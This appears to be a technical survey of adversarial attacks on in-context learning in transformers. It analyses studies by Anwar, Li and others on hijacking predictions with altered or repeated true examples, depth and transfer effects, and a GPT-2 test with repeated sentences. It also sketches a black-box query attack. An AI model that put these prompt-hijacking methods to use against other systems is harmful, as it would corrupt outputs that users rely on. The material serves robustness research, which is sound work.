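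Attacks can transfer between models that differ only in their random seed. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers with different seeds, each about 95% accurate on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. They searched for a single perturbation that would make some of the classifiers mistake 20 images of one class for another chosen class. When they added it to the raw images, it worked on the classifiers not used in the search about as often as on those used, or slightly less often. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) had already found that the decision boundaries of different image models lie close together, although it also describes cases where attacks do not transfer.

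Regression is a stricter test of transfer than classification. A classification attack only has to move the image across a decision boundary, so many different outputs count as success, whereas a regression attack has to produce a particular number. If a victim's prediction moves three quarters of the way to a target at α = 1, its mean targeted attack error is about 2.5, which looks like a failure when the source model's error is near zero. Two models whose predictions differ moderately on a strange prompt can therefore show poor transfer even if their methods are not very different.

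Attacked prompts are also unlike anything in training. Standard training rewards correct answers only on normally distributed inputs with consistent labels, and a larger model has more ways to behave on other inputs without losing accuracy on these. Two models might both approximate least squares closely on ordinary prompts but extrapolate differently when an input vector is several times its usual length. Whether they use two algorithms or one algorithm with two sets of errors is partly a matter of definition. Answering that question would also require examining the models' internal computations, and Anwar and colleagues call for work of that kind.

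Some separate evidence suggests that transformers find more than one way to solve regression. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes weights that let a small transformer compute the least-squares answer through layer normalisation. In some training runs, the network mainly used this construction but also relied on a further mechanism to improve the fit. The paper concludes that even this very simple task may have several types of solver.

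*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (Inkawhich, 2021) reports that the choice of attack algorithm can also have a large effect on transfer between image classifiers. Attacks on a network's intermediate layers appeared more potent than attacks on its output. Anwar and colleagues used only attacks on the output.

Poor transfer does not make the large models safe. An attack on three inputs can adjust 60 numbers and has to meet only one condition, that the prediction equals y_bad, so each model has its own large set of successful attacks. Gradient descent on one model stops at the first one it reaches, which may not work on the other model. An attacker with the weights of both could look for a prompt that works on both. An attacker who can only run the target model can estimate each gradient from about 61 runs, one on the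 current prompt and one more for each of the 60 numbers, with that number changed slightly. A hundred steps would take about 6,100 runs and need no surrogate model.

### To and from least squares

Anwar and colleagues attacked ordinary least squares and these transformers separately, altering three inputs or seven labels, and compared the two sets of predictions on the resulting prompts. The predictions differed more as α increased. Many researchers have held since Garg and colleagues' results that these transformers learn to compute least squares, but if they did so exactly, the predictions would match and every attack would transfer in both directions.

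For feature attacks, the gap between the predictions of transformers and least squares was considerably larger on prompts made by attacking a transformer than on prompts made by attacking least squares. Some transformers stayed fairly close to least squares on the second kind of prompt, and others did not. For label attacks, this asymmetry appeared only in the 12-layer and 16-layer models. The 16-layer model behaved oddly throughout, as the 2-layer and 12-layer models sometimes did. Anwar and colleagues take the asymmetry as a sign that transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

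An approximate copy of least squares would show the same asymmetry. An attack on the copy searches for prompts that move its prediction to y_bad, and the copy's errors add ways to do this that don't work on least squares itself. An attack on least squares is not optimized to exploit those errors.

The two attacks also differed in strength, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The attack on least squares took ten times as many steps as the attack on transformers, but its step size was 100 times smaller for inputs and 10,000 times smaller for labels. For gradients of similar size, it can change an input only about a tenth as much in total. It may therefore have changed the prompts less, especially when it altered labels, and any two reasonable regression methods would agree on prompts that had barely changed. Repeating the comparison with alterations of matched size would remove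 this difficulty.

In the published version of their paper, Anwar and colleagues report that attacks transfer poorly between transformers and either least squares or one-step gradient descent. They conclude only that there "could be qualitative differences" between the algorithms. Hill, Eyre and Creager reject the least-squares account outright in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*.

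Transformers also depart from standard algorithms when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless problems equivalent to 20 examples with five-dimensional inputs, then tested it on inputs from the same distribution but labels from a different one. Gradient descent coped with the change because its speed of convergence depends on the inputs, whose distribution stayed the same. The transformer's accuracy deteriorated badly. A convolution-based model called BaseConv, applied repeatedly like an iterative algorithm, had 10,000 times less error than the transformer on the unfamiliar labels. The transformer failed to match gradient descent even though the prompts contained no outliers, since every example was correct and consistent with the others.

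## Misleading a classifier with correctly labelled examples

Li and colleagues allow the attacker to use only correctly labelled examples, whereas Anwar and colleagues allow any pair of input and label. A defender who checked every label in Li and colleagues' setting would therefore find nothing to remove. Their preprint dates from 21 February 2025, and the paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The NeurIPS abstract differs from the preprint's only in citing "numerical and real-world experiments" instead of just numerical ones, although the preprint already included a test on pretrained GPT-2 models. The theorem numbers and conditions below follow the preprint.

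### A query close to the boundary

In this section, n is the number of examples in a training prompt, and N is the number that the attacker puts in the test prompt. Training inputs are standard normal. β*, the average of w, is the part of the task that the model has memorised. In the simulations, each coordinate of w comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.1, and w is then rescaled to length one. If the mean is 1 in all 20 dimensions, w typically lies about 17 degrees from the average direction, so β* alone classifies roughly 90% of random queries correctly.

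The attacker's query has the form x_query = x_⊥ + σw, where x_⊥ lies on the boundary w·x = 0 and σ is the query's signed distance from that boundary. When σ is positive, the correct answer is +1, and the N hijacking copies have the input x_hc = x_⊥ and the label y_hc = −1. The case where σ is negative is a mirror image.

This label is correct only after the tiny shift across the boundary, since w·x_⊥ = 0. The proofs omit the shift to simplify the algebra. The model's prediction is continuous in the example's input, so a small enough shift barely changes the prediction.

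A true label can mislead because the model learns by reducing squared error. The best linear predictor of a ±1 label from standard normal inputs is c·(w·x), with c = √(2/π), or about 0.8. Near the boundary this predictor gives almost zero while the label is −1, so even the ideal weights have an error of about 1 on the hijacking example. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce that error. In an ordinary prompt, points just across the boundary with the label +1 change the weights in the opposite direction, but the attacker leaves those points out. The perceptron, a linear classification algorithm, updates its weights only when it misclassifies an example, so if it started from the correct w, this attack would not change them.

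### Gradient descent from memory

In the multi-layer result of Ahn and colleagues, the L gradient steps start from zero weights. Li and colleagues begin their argument by proving, in Proposition 4.1, that the steps can start from any weights w_0, so these weights can represent what the model has memorised.

Their construction adds an embedding, a linear map applied to the prompt before the first layer. It replaces each label y_i with y_i − w_0·x_i, the error of the starting weights on that example. The query's label slot holds a zero, so it becomes −w_0·x_query. Each layer then updates all these errors as a gradient step would, and the last slot ends up holding the prediction with its sign reversed. In symbols, a layer with step size α computes

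w_{l+1} = w_l − α Σ (w_l·x_i − y_i) x_i.

This sum has no factor of 1/n, unlike the one-layer formula in the first section, and the difference matters a great deal.

Theorem 4.3 then gives the best values for training prompts, assuming every layer uses the same α. The best starting point is cβ*, and the best step size is of order 1/(nL), ignoring logarithmic factors. The step size shrinks with n because the sum has n terms, and with L because the total update is split across more steps. The theorem requires w to lie within 90 degrees of β*, and n to be at least of order d² and at least of order dL, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

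The proof bounds the training loss by a sum of two terms and minimises that bound over α, rather than the loss itself. The first term, (1 − αn)^{2L}, measures how much of the initial error in the weights remains after L steps, and it falls as α grows. The second is proportional to αdL and rises with α. It accounts for the noise introduced because a label shows only the sign of w·x. The two terms balance at about α = log(n/d)/(2nL).

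### What N copies do to the prediction

Because all the hijacking examples are identical, the effect of L steps has a short formula. Write f_l(x) = w_l·x for the prediction after l layers. One step on N copies changes the weights by

w_{l+1} − w_l = αN (y_hc − f_l(x_hc)) x_hc.

Taking the dot product with x_hc shows that each layer multiplies the error on the hijacking example by the same factor, ρ = 1 − αN‖x_hc‖². After L layers the error is ρ^L times its initial value, so the prediction at x_hc has moved by (1 − ρ^L)(y_hc − f_0(x_hc)).

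The query moves by exactly the same amount. Every change to the weights is a multiple of x_hc, and the query differs from x_hc only by σw, which is perpendicular to it. So

f_L(x_query) = f_0(x_query) + (1 − ρ^L)(y_hc − f_0(x_hc)).

For example, suppose the memorised weights give 0.6 for the query, which has the correct sign, and 0.2 for the hijacking example, whose label is −1, so the full correction at x_hc would be −1.2. Suppose αLN‖x_hc‖² = 0.6 for any number of layers. With one layer, ρ = 0.4 and the prediction falls to 0.6 − 0.6 · 1.2 = −0.12, so the attack succeeds. With eight layers, each step is an eighth of the size, so ρ = 0.925 and ρ⁸ is about 0.536. The prediction falls to about +0.04, which still has the correct sign.

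Eight small steps have less effect than one large step because each small step is computed from the remaining error, which shrinks along the way, whereas a single step applies the whole correction at the initial error. In this example the attack succeeds once ρ^L drops below one half, so αLN‖x_hc‖² has to exceed 0.5 for one layer and 0.66 for eight. The deeper model's advantage is therefore modest, since an attacker needs only about a third more copies. Further layers add little because ρ^L approaches a limit as L grows.

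### The error bound

Theorem 4.5 turns the formula into an error rate by averaging over queries. Since f_0(x_query) equals f_0(x_hc) + cσ(w·β*), the final prediction is positive exactly when

cσ(w·β*) > 1 − ρ^L (1 + f_0(x_hc)).

Queries far enough from the boundary are safe, and the attack raises the distance that a query needs. If σ is uniformly distributed over an interval, the share of queries below a threshold rises in a straight line with that threshold. The term f_0(x_hc) is as often positive as negative and cancels on average. The length of x_hc squared is close to d, and α is of order 1/(nL), which gives

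error ≤ c_1 − c_2 (1 − Θ(Nd/(nL)))^L.

Θ(z) means a quantity equal to z up to constant and, in this theorem, logarithmic factors. The positive constants c_1 and c_2 depend on the distributions of σ and w. If the constant hidden in Θ is the same throughout, the bound rises with the number of copies and falls with training length and depth.

The theorem covers a fairly narrow range of N. Besides the conditions on n above, it requires N to be at least of order n/d^{3/2} and at most of order n/d. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this means between about 4 and 20 copies when d = 20 and n = 400. Below this range, Lemma 4.4 applies, and the error is nearly the same as with no examples. The theorem doesn't cover N above this range, although an attacker can easily add more copies.

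The result is also only an upper bound on the error. A smaller upper bound for deep models does not prove that their error is lower, since a shallow model's error could be well below its own bound. In the proof, c_1 and c_2 are averages over the tasks for which the threshold falls within the range of σ. That set can change with N, n and L, so treating c_1 and c_2 as constants is an approximation.

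### Why the training length matters

The training prompt length n affects the formula more directly than depth does, though the abstract emphasizes depth. A model trained on long prompts learns a small step size α because each step sums over many examples. If it is later given only a few copies of one example, these small steps have little effect. At a fixed depth, and ignoring logarithms, doubling n halves αN‖x_hc‖², so the attacker needs twice as many copies for the same effect.

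This protection depends on the layers summing the examples' contributions instead of averaging them. If each layer divided by the number of examples in the current prompt, N identical copies would have the same effect as one. A single copy would then have as much weight as a whole training prompt, and the bound would depend on N and n at most logarithmically. A model that divides by a fixed number, such as the training length, behaves like the summing model.

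If a few misleading copies can't change a model's prediction, the model also learns slowly from a few examples that weren't chosen to mislead, because the formula treats both alike. This matters less in the setup of Li and colleagues than it would elsewhere, since β* already gives a good answer to most ordinary queries.

### Whether trained models take these steps

Proposition 4.1 proves that suitable weights exist, and Theorem 4.3 describes the best ones within a restricted family, but neither proves that training reaches those weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow finds the optimum, but only for a single layer trained on regression. With several layers, the prediction is a high-degree polynomial in the weights, and training may stop at other weights or find a better solution outside the family.

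One of the two restrictions on the family is that every direction has the same step size. Li and colleagues chose this because the inputs are equally spread in all directions, but the task vector w varies mostly at right angles to β*. A well-trained layer might therefore take smaller steps along β*, where it has little left to learn.

They also give every layer the same step size, citing Proposition 4.2, but that proposition shows only that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, not that equal steps are best. Suppose the inputs' squared spread, scaled to average 1 across directions, ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. Two steps of size 1 leave 25% of the initial error in the worst direction, while steps of about 0.74 and 1.55 leave at most 14%. For a given total step size, equal steps are the most favourable case for robustness, because the product of the factors 1 − α_l N‖x_hc‖² is largest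 when the factors are equal (as long as all are positive), so the assumption slightly overstates the model's robustness.

The comparison between depths has a more serious problem. The example above kept the total step αL fixed, but Theorem 4.3 determines α only up to constants and logarithms, and the best constant can change with L. When the training inputs are perfectly even, so that Σ x_i x_iᵀ = nI, L steps close exactly a fraction g = 1 − (1 − αn)^L of the gap between the starting weights and the least-squares fit to the examples. The training loss depends on α and L only through g, so the best g is the same at every depth. If it is 0.9, one layer needs αn = 0.9, while eight layers need αn = 0.25 each, or 2.0 in total. The deeper model takes smaller steps, as the theorem requires, but their total is more than twice the single layer's step.

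Tuning the steps in this way reverses the result of the earlier example. An attack that gives αN‖x_hc‖² = 0.6 in the one-layer model gives about 0.167 per layer in the eight-layer model. The one-layer prediction is still −0.12, but the eight-layer prediction is now −0.32.

Which model is safer depends on r = N‖x_hc‖²/n, the strength of the copies along their own direction relative to a training prompt. In the even case,

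ρ^L = (1 − r + r(1 − g)^{1/L})^L.

This falls as L grows if r is below 1, so extra layers make the hijack stronger. They make it weaker if r is above 1, provided the steps are small enough to keep ρ from becoming negative. The theorem's condition that n be at least of order Nd keeps r below about 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which leaves those constants open, but it means the bound alone isn't enough to show that depth helps.

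### The synthetic experiments

Li and colleagues first ran gradient descent without a transformer. They trained a linear model in 15, 20 and 25 dimensions for one to eight steps and used a grid search to find the best starting scale c and step size α. The best α fell as the number of steps and examples grew, as Theorem 4.3 predicts. On hijacking prompts with σ = 0.1, accuracy improved with more steps. The fall in α doesn't settle the question about totals, because α also falls with L in the even case, where the total rises.

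They then trained linear transformers of different depths with d = 20 and 10, 20, 30 or 40 examples per prompt. Training ran for 600,000 steps on batches of 5,000 prompts. On ordinary test prompts, accuracy was high with very few examples and rose with more, so the models had memorised β* and could adjust it to the task. Deeper models reached higher accuracy, and did so faster.

On hijacking prompts, accuracy fell as the number of copies grew and settled at 50%. Before it reached that level, deeper models were considerably more accurate, and models trained on longer prompts declined more slowly. Both trends match the direction of the theory, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. With d = 20, the theorem requires n of order 400, ten times the longest training prompt. When n = 40, three copies are enough to give r = 1.4. This is in the range where extra layers help even if the total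 step grows, although the inputs in such short prompts are far from evenly spread.

The 50% plateau is harder to explain. Li and colleagues interpret it as random classification, but under the gradient-descent formula, accuracy should approach 0% for an odd number of layers and 100% for an even number as N grows. This is because ρ becomes a large negative number, so ρ^L is negative when L is odd and positive when L is even, while 1 + f_0(x_hc) is almost always positive. The trained models therefore seem to be doing something other than equal gradient steps on long hijacking prompts.

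Such prompts are very unlike the training data. In a prompt of 40 random inputs, the squared components along any one direction typically add up to at most about 110. Each copy of x_hc contributes about 19 along its own direction, so six copies exceed that. Small weights outside the theoretical pattern, which hardly affect ordinary prompts, could dominate the prediction on these prompts. If the sign of their effect were unrelated to the correct label, accuracy would be about 50%. Comparing individual predictions at odd and even depths would help test this.

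Li and colleagues also varied the distance σ from 0.8 down to 0.1. The models always answered correctly at the larger distances with few copies, but accuracy dropped markedly as the query approached the boundary. Part of that drop is unrelated to hijacking. If w is distributed as described above, β* alone correctly classifies more than 99% of the queries at σ = 0.8 but only about 63% at σ = 0.1.

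At the smallest distance, it is unclear whether a good learner should resist the misleading example. An ideal learner here is one that knows the distribution of w and treats x_hc, labelled −1, as a randomly chosen example. If β* favours neither label at x_hc, then at σ = 0.1 about three quarters of the weight vectors consistent with that label also put the query on the negative side, so the ideal learner would wrongly answer −1. At σ = 0.8 only about 1% of them do, so an error there is a fault in the learning algorithm. The ideal learner would also ignore repetition, because a second copy of a correctly labelled example adds no information, whereas the gradient-descent model moves further with each of the first few copies.

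The same experiment gave similar results with standard GPT-2-style transformers trained from scratch on the synthetic data. Accuracy fell as the number of copies grew and then levelled off, and deeper models did better. The summing mechanism cannot work in exactly the same way in these models, because softmax weights add up to one however many copies the prompt contains. Extra copies can still take a larger share of the attention from the query's own column, up to a limit.

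## Whether more layers protect a model

In Li and colleagues' synthetic experiments, deeper classifiers were harder to mislead. Anwar and colleagues looked for the same effect in regression and found that adding layers did not consistently improve robustness. They tested GPT-2-style models with 2 to 16 layers, using the gradient-based attack described earlier with targets at α = 1.

Architecture doesn't explain the disagreement. Both groups followed the setup of Garg and colleagues and kept the width at 256 (the length of the vector that the network maintains for each column) and the number of attention heads at eight, whatever the depth. Most other features of the two experiments differ:

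| | Classification (Li and colleagues) | Regression (Anwar and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task vector w | varies around a fixed average β* | has mean zero |
| Attacker's examples | identical copies with a true label | any values, optimised against each model |
| Unaltered examples in the prompt | none | all but the altered few |
| The attack succeeds if | the predicted sign is wrong | the prediction is close to y_bad |
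| Effect of more layers | higher accuracy under attack | no consistent gain |

### Repeated true sentences in GPT-2

Li and colleagues also tested the pretrained GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Without added context, the models complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". They then put copies of a true sentence, "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball", before the prompt. Two copies changed the 12-layer model's answer to "basketball". The 24-layer model needed eight copies, and the 36-layer model needed eleven.

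Sport was one of four question types. Each type had a fixed template and 300 to 700 facts, most of them from the CounterFact dataset. For languages, the added sentence names a language that a person did not speak, and the question asks for the person's native language. For countries, it names a country where the person does not live, and the question asks about citizenship. For cities, it names a city where a landmark is not located, and the question asks where the landmark is. Li and colleagues added copies of the added sentence until the answer changed, then averaged the number needed for each model, this time including the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. They report that deeper models needed more copies.

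These averages exclude every fact for which the answer never changed before the prompt reached the model's maximum length. If the deepest model had more of these exclusions than the others, its average is too low and the real difference is larger than reported. The averages may also cover different facts for different models. Counting each failed attack as "more than the maximum" and comparing medians would avoid both problems.

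A more serious difficulty is that the models differ in more than depth. GPT-2 XL has four times as many layers as the smallest model, but it is also about twice as wide and has roughly twelve times as many parameters. A larger model may have learned the facts better. If it starts with a bigger lead for "tennis" over "basketball", closing the gap takes more copies of the added sentence, even when each copy has the same effect. It may also handle the word "not" better. The added sentence gives no reason to answer "basketball", whereas the hijacking example in the linear problem does have the opposite label.

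### A ceiling on the benefit of depth

The error bound of Li and colleagues depends on depth through the expression (1 − x/L)^L, where L is the number of layers and x is proportional to Nd/n. The expression gives the share of the initial error on the hijacking example that remains after L layers, so a higher value means that the copies have moved the prediction less. For x = 0.5, it is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two, 0.59 with four and 0.60 with eight. As L grows, it rises toward a limit of e^(−x), or 0.61, so adding the second layer provides more than half of the possible gain.

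The limit exists because many small steps of fixed total length approximate gradient flow, which shrinks the error exponentially. Once the steps are small, reducing their size further has almost no effect.

Finer steps therefore can't explain the GPT-2 results, although Li and colleagues suggest that they might. Between 12 and 48 layers, the expression rises only from 0.600 to 0.605. If an attack succeeds once half of the error is gone, it needs 2% more copies against a 36-layer model than against a 12-layer one. If 99% of the error has to go, it needs 13% more. In the Nadal example, the 36-layer model took eleven copies and the 12-layer model took two. Training length, the other source of protection in the bound, can't explain this difference either, since all the GPT-2 models have the same context limit of 1,024 tokens.

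These figures assume the same total step at every depth. The limit is also purely algebraic, because the theorem requires n to be at least of order dL. With d = 20 and n = 400 this allows about 20 layers, ignoring constants and logarithms. A deeper model needs longer training prompts to satisfy the condition, and these reduce x themselves. (The sentence after the theorem in the preprint says that the expression rises with N and falls with n and L. The reverse is true, but the conclusions about robustness are correct because the expression enters the bound with a minus sign.)

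### How both results can hold

Li and colleagues' attack doesn't adapt to the model, so a model that reacts less to the given copies counts as more robust. Anwar and colleagues search for new false examples for each model, and if a model reacts less, the search can compensate by changing the examples more.

The worked example in the previous section shows how small that change can be. The copies moved the one-layer model's prediction from 0.6 to −0.12, but left the eight-layer model's at +0.04. If the attacker could choose the label freely, a label of −1.35 instead of −1 would also bring the eight-layer prediction down to −0.12. A label of −1.40 would be enough at any depth.

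The choice of metric also matters. Measured by accuracy, the eight-layer model is right and the one-layer model is wrong, yet the attack moved the eight-layer model's prediction 77% as far as the one-layer model's. A distance measure such as targeted attack error would show a modest difference, which variation between training runs could easily hide.

The two experiments also test different abilities. The classifier's context contains only misleading copies, so it can resist them only by relying on β*. A regression model that relied only on what it learned in training would predict zero. To resist hijacking, it has to recover w from the unaltered examples and discount the false ones. Extra layers might improve a model's use of what it learned in training without improving its ability to find outliers, especially since ordinary training prompts contain none.

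### When extra layers magnify an error

Depth can also make a linear transformer more fragile, because a deep model can fit its training distribution too closely. Some depth is still necessary. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) studies regression problems in which the spread of the inputs varies across prompts and directions. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared spread allowed, a network whose layers carry out preconditioned gradient steps needs on the order of √κ layers to solve all these problems. Without that restriction on the weights, the minimum is on the order of log κ.

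For example, suppose the inputs in each prompt have the same squared spread s in every direction. A layer with step size a multiplies the error in the estimated weights by 1 − as, so L layers multiply it by the product of L such factors. If s is always 1, 2 or 10 in training, three layers with step sizes 1, 1/2 and 1/10 reduce the error to zero, because one factor is zero for each value. At s = 8, however, the product is (−7) · (−3) · 0.2 = 4.2, so the prediction error is about four times what it would be if the model predicted zero. Adding a fourth training value, 1.5, and a fourth layer to fit it changes the product at s = 8 to about −18, which makes the error more than four times as large as with three layers.

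Gatmiry and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any κ of at least 10, they give a training distribution on which some L-layer model has zero loss, but its loss on prompts from the middle of the range grows at least in proportion to 9^(L−1). Test prompts then need to differ only very slightly from the training prompts, on average, to cause a substantial error: the shift is of order L/(d · 9^(L−1)) in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must be moved to match the other.

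The proposed remedy is a looped transformer, which passes the prompt through the same layer L times. Every step then has the same size, so the model cannot fit each training value separately. If large spreads are common enough in every direction during training, the best looped model stays accurate on almost any distribution within the range. In the example above, the best shared step for three loops is about 0.16, which leaves 2% of the error at s = 8 but 59% at s = 1, one of the training values. The looped model therefore needs more passes to become accurate.

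In experiments with ten-dimensional inputs and 20 examples per prompt, Gatmiry and colleagues trained both kinds of linear model on a few evenly spaced values of the spread between 1 and 8, then tested them on values up to 0.5 away. The looped models were more robust throughout, and their advantage was greatest when training used the fewest values.

The theorem concerns one of the possible minima for a specially chosen training distribution. Gaussian inputs cover a continuous range of spreads, and a model with a fixed number of steps cannot have zero error on all of them, so Li and colleagues' models do not necessarily have this weakness. The theorem also does not involve an attacker.

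The examples in a hijacking prompt have an extremely unusual spread, since they all lie along one direction. If a trained network's steps are unequal, contrary to what Li and colleagues assume, the repeated examples could push the prediction well past their own label, or even in the opposite direction.

An altered regression example can have such an effect even when the steps are equal. With 40 clean examples in 20 dimensions, the average squared spread along any direction rarely exceeds 3. One input of length 13.6, the size calculated earlier for a feature attack on the one-layer model, raises it to about 5.6 along that input's direction. With a step size of 0.5, each layer multiplies the error in that direction by −1.8, and eight layers multiply it by about 110. An attacker could probably hijack a deep linear transformer with a smaller input than a shallow one would require. Layer normalisation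 limits this kind of growth in GPT-2-style models, so the growth probably doesn't explain the results of Anwar and colleagues.

### Depth and size in pretrained models

Larger pretrained models give little evidence about depth alone. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) flipped the labels of some examples in prompts for 21 language models and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters tolerated a share of 0.60 with four examples, and a 28-layer model with 7 billion tolerated 0.57. The paper attributes this to the smaller model's greater depth. But in the Cerebras-GPT family, a model with 1.3 billion parameters tolerated 0.20, while a shallower one with 590 million tolerated 0.30.

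The Qwen difference is too small to support a conclusion. With four examples, the attacker can change the share only in steps of 0.25, and the results average only three random seeds. Both figures are also above 0.5, the largest share in the experiment's stated range. At 0.5, the labels of a two-class problem carry no information, so a model that still answers correctly must be using information from its training. The paper's theorem covers only one linear attention layer, so it doesn't settle whether more layers help. It also assumes that this layer performs ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), whereas the trained layer takes a single gradient step.

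*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) isolates depth more carefully, by fixing the total information that shallow and deep models may extract from the examples. It concludes that depth helps only when the information found by one layer changes what the next should extract. The paper doesn't study attacks, but its criterion suggests when depth could help against them. Identical copies contain only one example to learn from, so later layers have nothing more to extract. With one false example among 40, a rough first estimate of w would show which examples fit badly, and later layers could give those less weight.

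By this reasoning, depth should help most in regression, but Anwar and colleagues found no consistent gain there. Perhaps their models never learned such a check because training on clean prompts doesn't reward it. Adversarial training might reward it, and Kumano's guarantee for altered queries does require sufficient depth.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The largest regression model of Anwar and colleagues has under 13 million parameters, so a direct test would need fairly little compute. Researchers could train models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers at a fixed width, using ten or more random seeds for each depth. They would train separate models for regression and classification, once with w centred on zero and once with w centred on β*. They would then attack each model twice, first with the same altered prompts for every model and then with prompts optimised against that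 model. For each attack, they would record how far the prediction moved and whether the attack succeeded.

If memory explains the benefit of depth, deeper models should do better only when w is centred on β*. If the type of attack explains it, they should do better on the shared prompts but lose that advantage when the attacker optimises against them. If the scoring explains it, accuracy should rise with depth while the average movement of the prediction hardly changes.

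Deeper models also tend to be more accurate on clean prompts, so the comparison should use models with equal clean error, which may mean stopping the deeper models' training early. Looped models would provide another check. They have the same number of parameters at every depth, so any gain from added depth must come from the number of steps.

The optimised attack can keep all its labels correct. For example, 3x_⊥ lies on the classification boundary, as x_⊥ does, so an equally small shift gives it the same label. If β* favours neither label there, 3x_⊥ moves the one-layer model's prediction three times as far as x_⊥ does.

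The pretrained GPT-2 models allow a simpler test without retraining. Researchers could select facts for which the correct answer leads the false one by about the same amount in every model when there is no added context. If larger models still needed more copies, better knowledge of the facts would not fully explain why. Repeating the test with a neutral sentence containing the word "basketball" would show how much of the effect comes from repeating the word alone.

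## Varied training tasks and prompts with outliers

A model's training prompts may matter as much as its depth. They can vary in the weight vector w, so that the model learns from more tasks, or they can include wrong examples. Apart from the adversarially trained models, the regression models described so far were trained on many tasks, with no wrong examples.

### More clean tasks

Anwar and colleagues prove Theorem 4.1 for a one-layer linear model trained on the population loss, which is the average error over all possible w and corresponds to infinitely many training tasks. One false example can still make the model output any prediction, so a shortage of clean tasks cannot explain this weakness.

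Other training prompts would not remove the weakness either. With a finite set of tasks, the symmetry between w and −w breaks, and training may leave the weights r and s from the proof nonzero. Writing u for A x_query and t for s · x_query, the contribution of an example (x, y) to the prediction is

(1/M) · (r·x + p·y) · (u·x + t·y).

For almost every query, r and u point in different directions. The attacker can then choose an input x that makes the first bracket equal to 1 and the second equal to any number. If r is zero, the first bracket is p·y and the second can still take any value. One altered input can therefore hijack a single-head linear layer regardless of its training prompts, unless its weights are degenerate (all zero, for example).

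This argument does not extend to deeper or softmax models, which can compute functions that discount an outlier. The number of training tasks could in principle affect whether a trained model computes such a function, but clean prompts do little to favour a robust one. When the labels contain no noise and the prompt has enough examples, least squares and least trimmed squares both recover w exactly. They make the same predictions on every such task, so adding more of these tasks cannot favour either method.

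In the experiments, each GPT-2-style model was trained on 32 million weight vectors, yet altering one input was still usually enough to hijack it. The training tasks were all of one kind, however, with normally distributed inputs and exact labels. Training on tasks with occasional large label errors would favor models that give less weight to surprising labels.

### From memorised tasks to regression

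The number of training tasks changes what a model learns. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers on a fixed list of weight vectors, drawing fresh inputs and label noise for each prompt. Each prompt had up to 16 examples, with eight-dimensional inputs and a noise variance of 0.25.

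Two estimators serve as baselines for the transformers. The memorising estimator averages the weight vectors on the list, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is that vector's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. It is the best predictor for the training tasks. The other estimator, ridge regression, is the best predictor when w is drawn from a normal distribution.

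The transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks performed like the memorising estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training on the same list of tasks changed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). It made the transformers more like the memorising estimator below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the input dimension, reaching about 2¹⁶ tasks for 32 dimensions. Anwar and colleagues used 32 million tasks, hundreds of times more than that threshold.

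Researchers disagree about what causes the change. Raventós and colleagues found that extra layers or width raised the threshold in a small model, which suggests that capacity matters. Nguyen (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, rejects limited capacity as the explanation and attributes the change to the relative speeds at which the model learns largely independent memorising and generalising circuits. For sequences generated by Markov chains, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that both capacity and the number of tasks govern one of the circuits involved. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same change for a balls-and-urns problem, so it is not specific to regression.

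The change affects which predictions an attacker can cause. Suppose inputs are single numbers and the memorising estimator's list contains only w = 1 and w = −1. The prompt has 16 examples from w = 1, with inputs of 1 or −1, and the noise variance is again 0.25. If the attacker adds one example with input 5 and label −5, the total squared error is 100 for w = 1 and 64 for w = −1, so the memorising estimator switches almost completely to −1. Ridge regression estimates w as −0.22. If the false label is −500 instead, the memorising estimator stays at −1, but the ridge regression estimate falls to about −60.

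So with the memorising estimator, an attacker can produce only the tasks on its list and mixtures of them, but a single example can make the estimator choose the wrong task. This also holds in higher dimensions, where a long enough false input, labelled to match any task on the list, can make the estimator choose that task. General regression doesn't restrict the attacker to the list and its mixtures. It is unclear whether trained transformers follow either estimator on such prompts, because Raventós and colleagues compared them on unaltered prompts. Attacking models trained on either side of the threshold would test this.

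### A guarantee for shifted tasks

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu allow an adversary to change the distribution of tasks at test time. The adversary may choose any distribution of weight vectors within Wasserstein distance ρ of the expected one. If m is the dimension of each attention head and N the number of examples, they bound the worst error by

normal error + C₁ ρ √(d/m) + C₂ ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N,

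where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. They conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows in proportion to √m.

This bound does not cover hijacking. When the adversary changes the weight vector, the labels of the examples and the correct answer to the query change with it, so the prompt is still a valid sample of the new task. A hijacker leaves the correct answer unchanged and makes some examples inconsistent with it. The difference is clearest at ρ = 0, where the tasks are exactly as expected and the bound reduces to the normal error plus a small term, yet one altered example can still hijack the layer.

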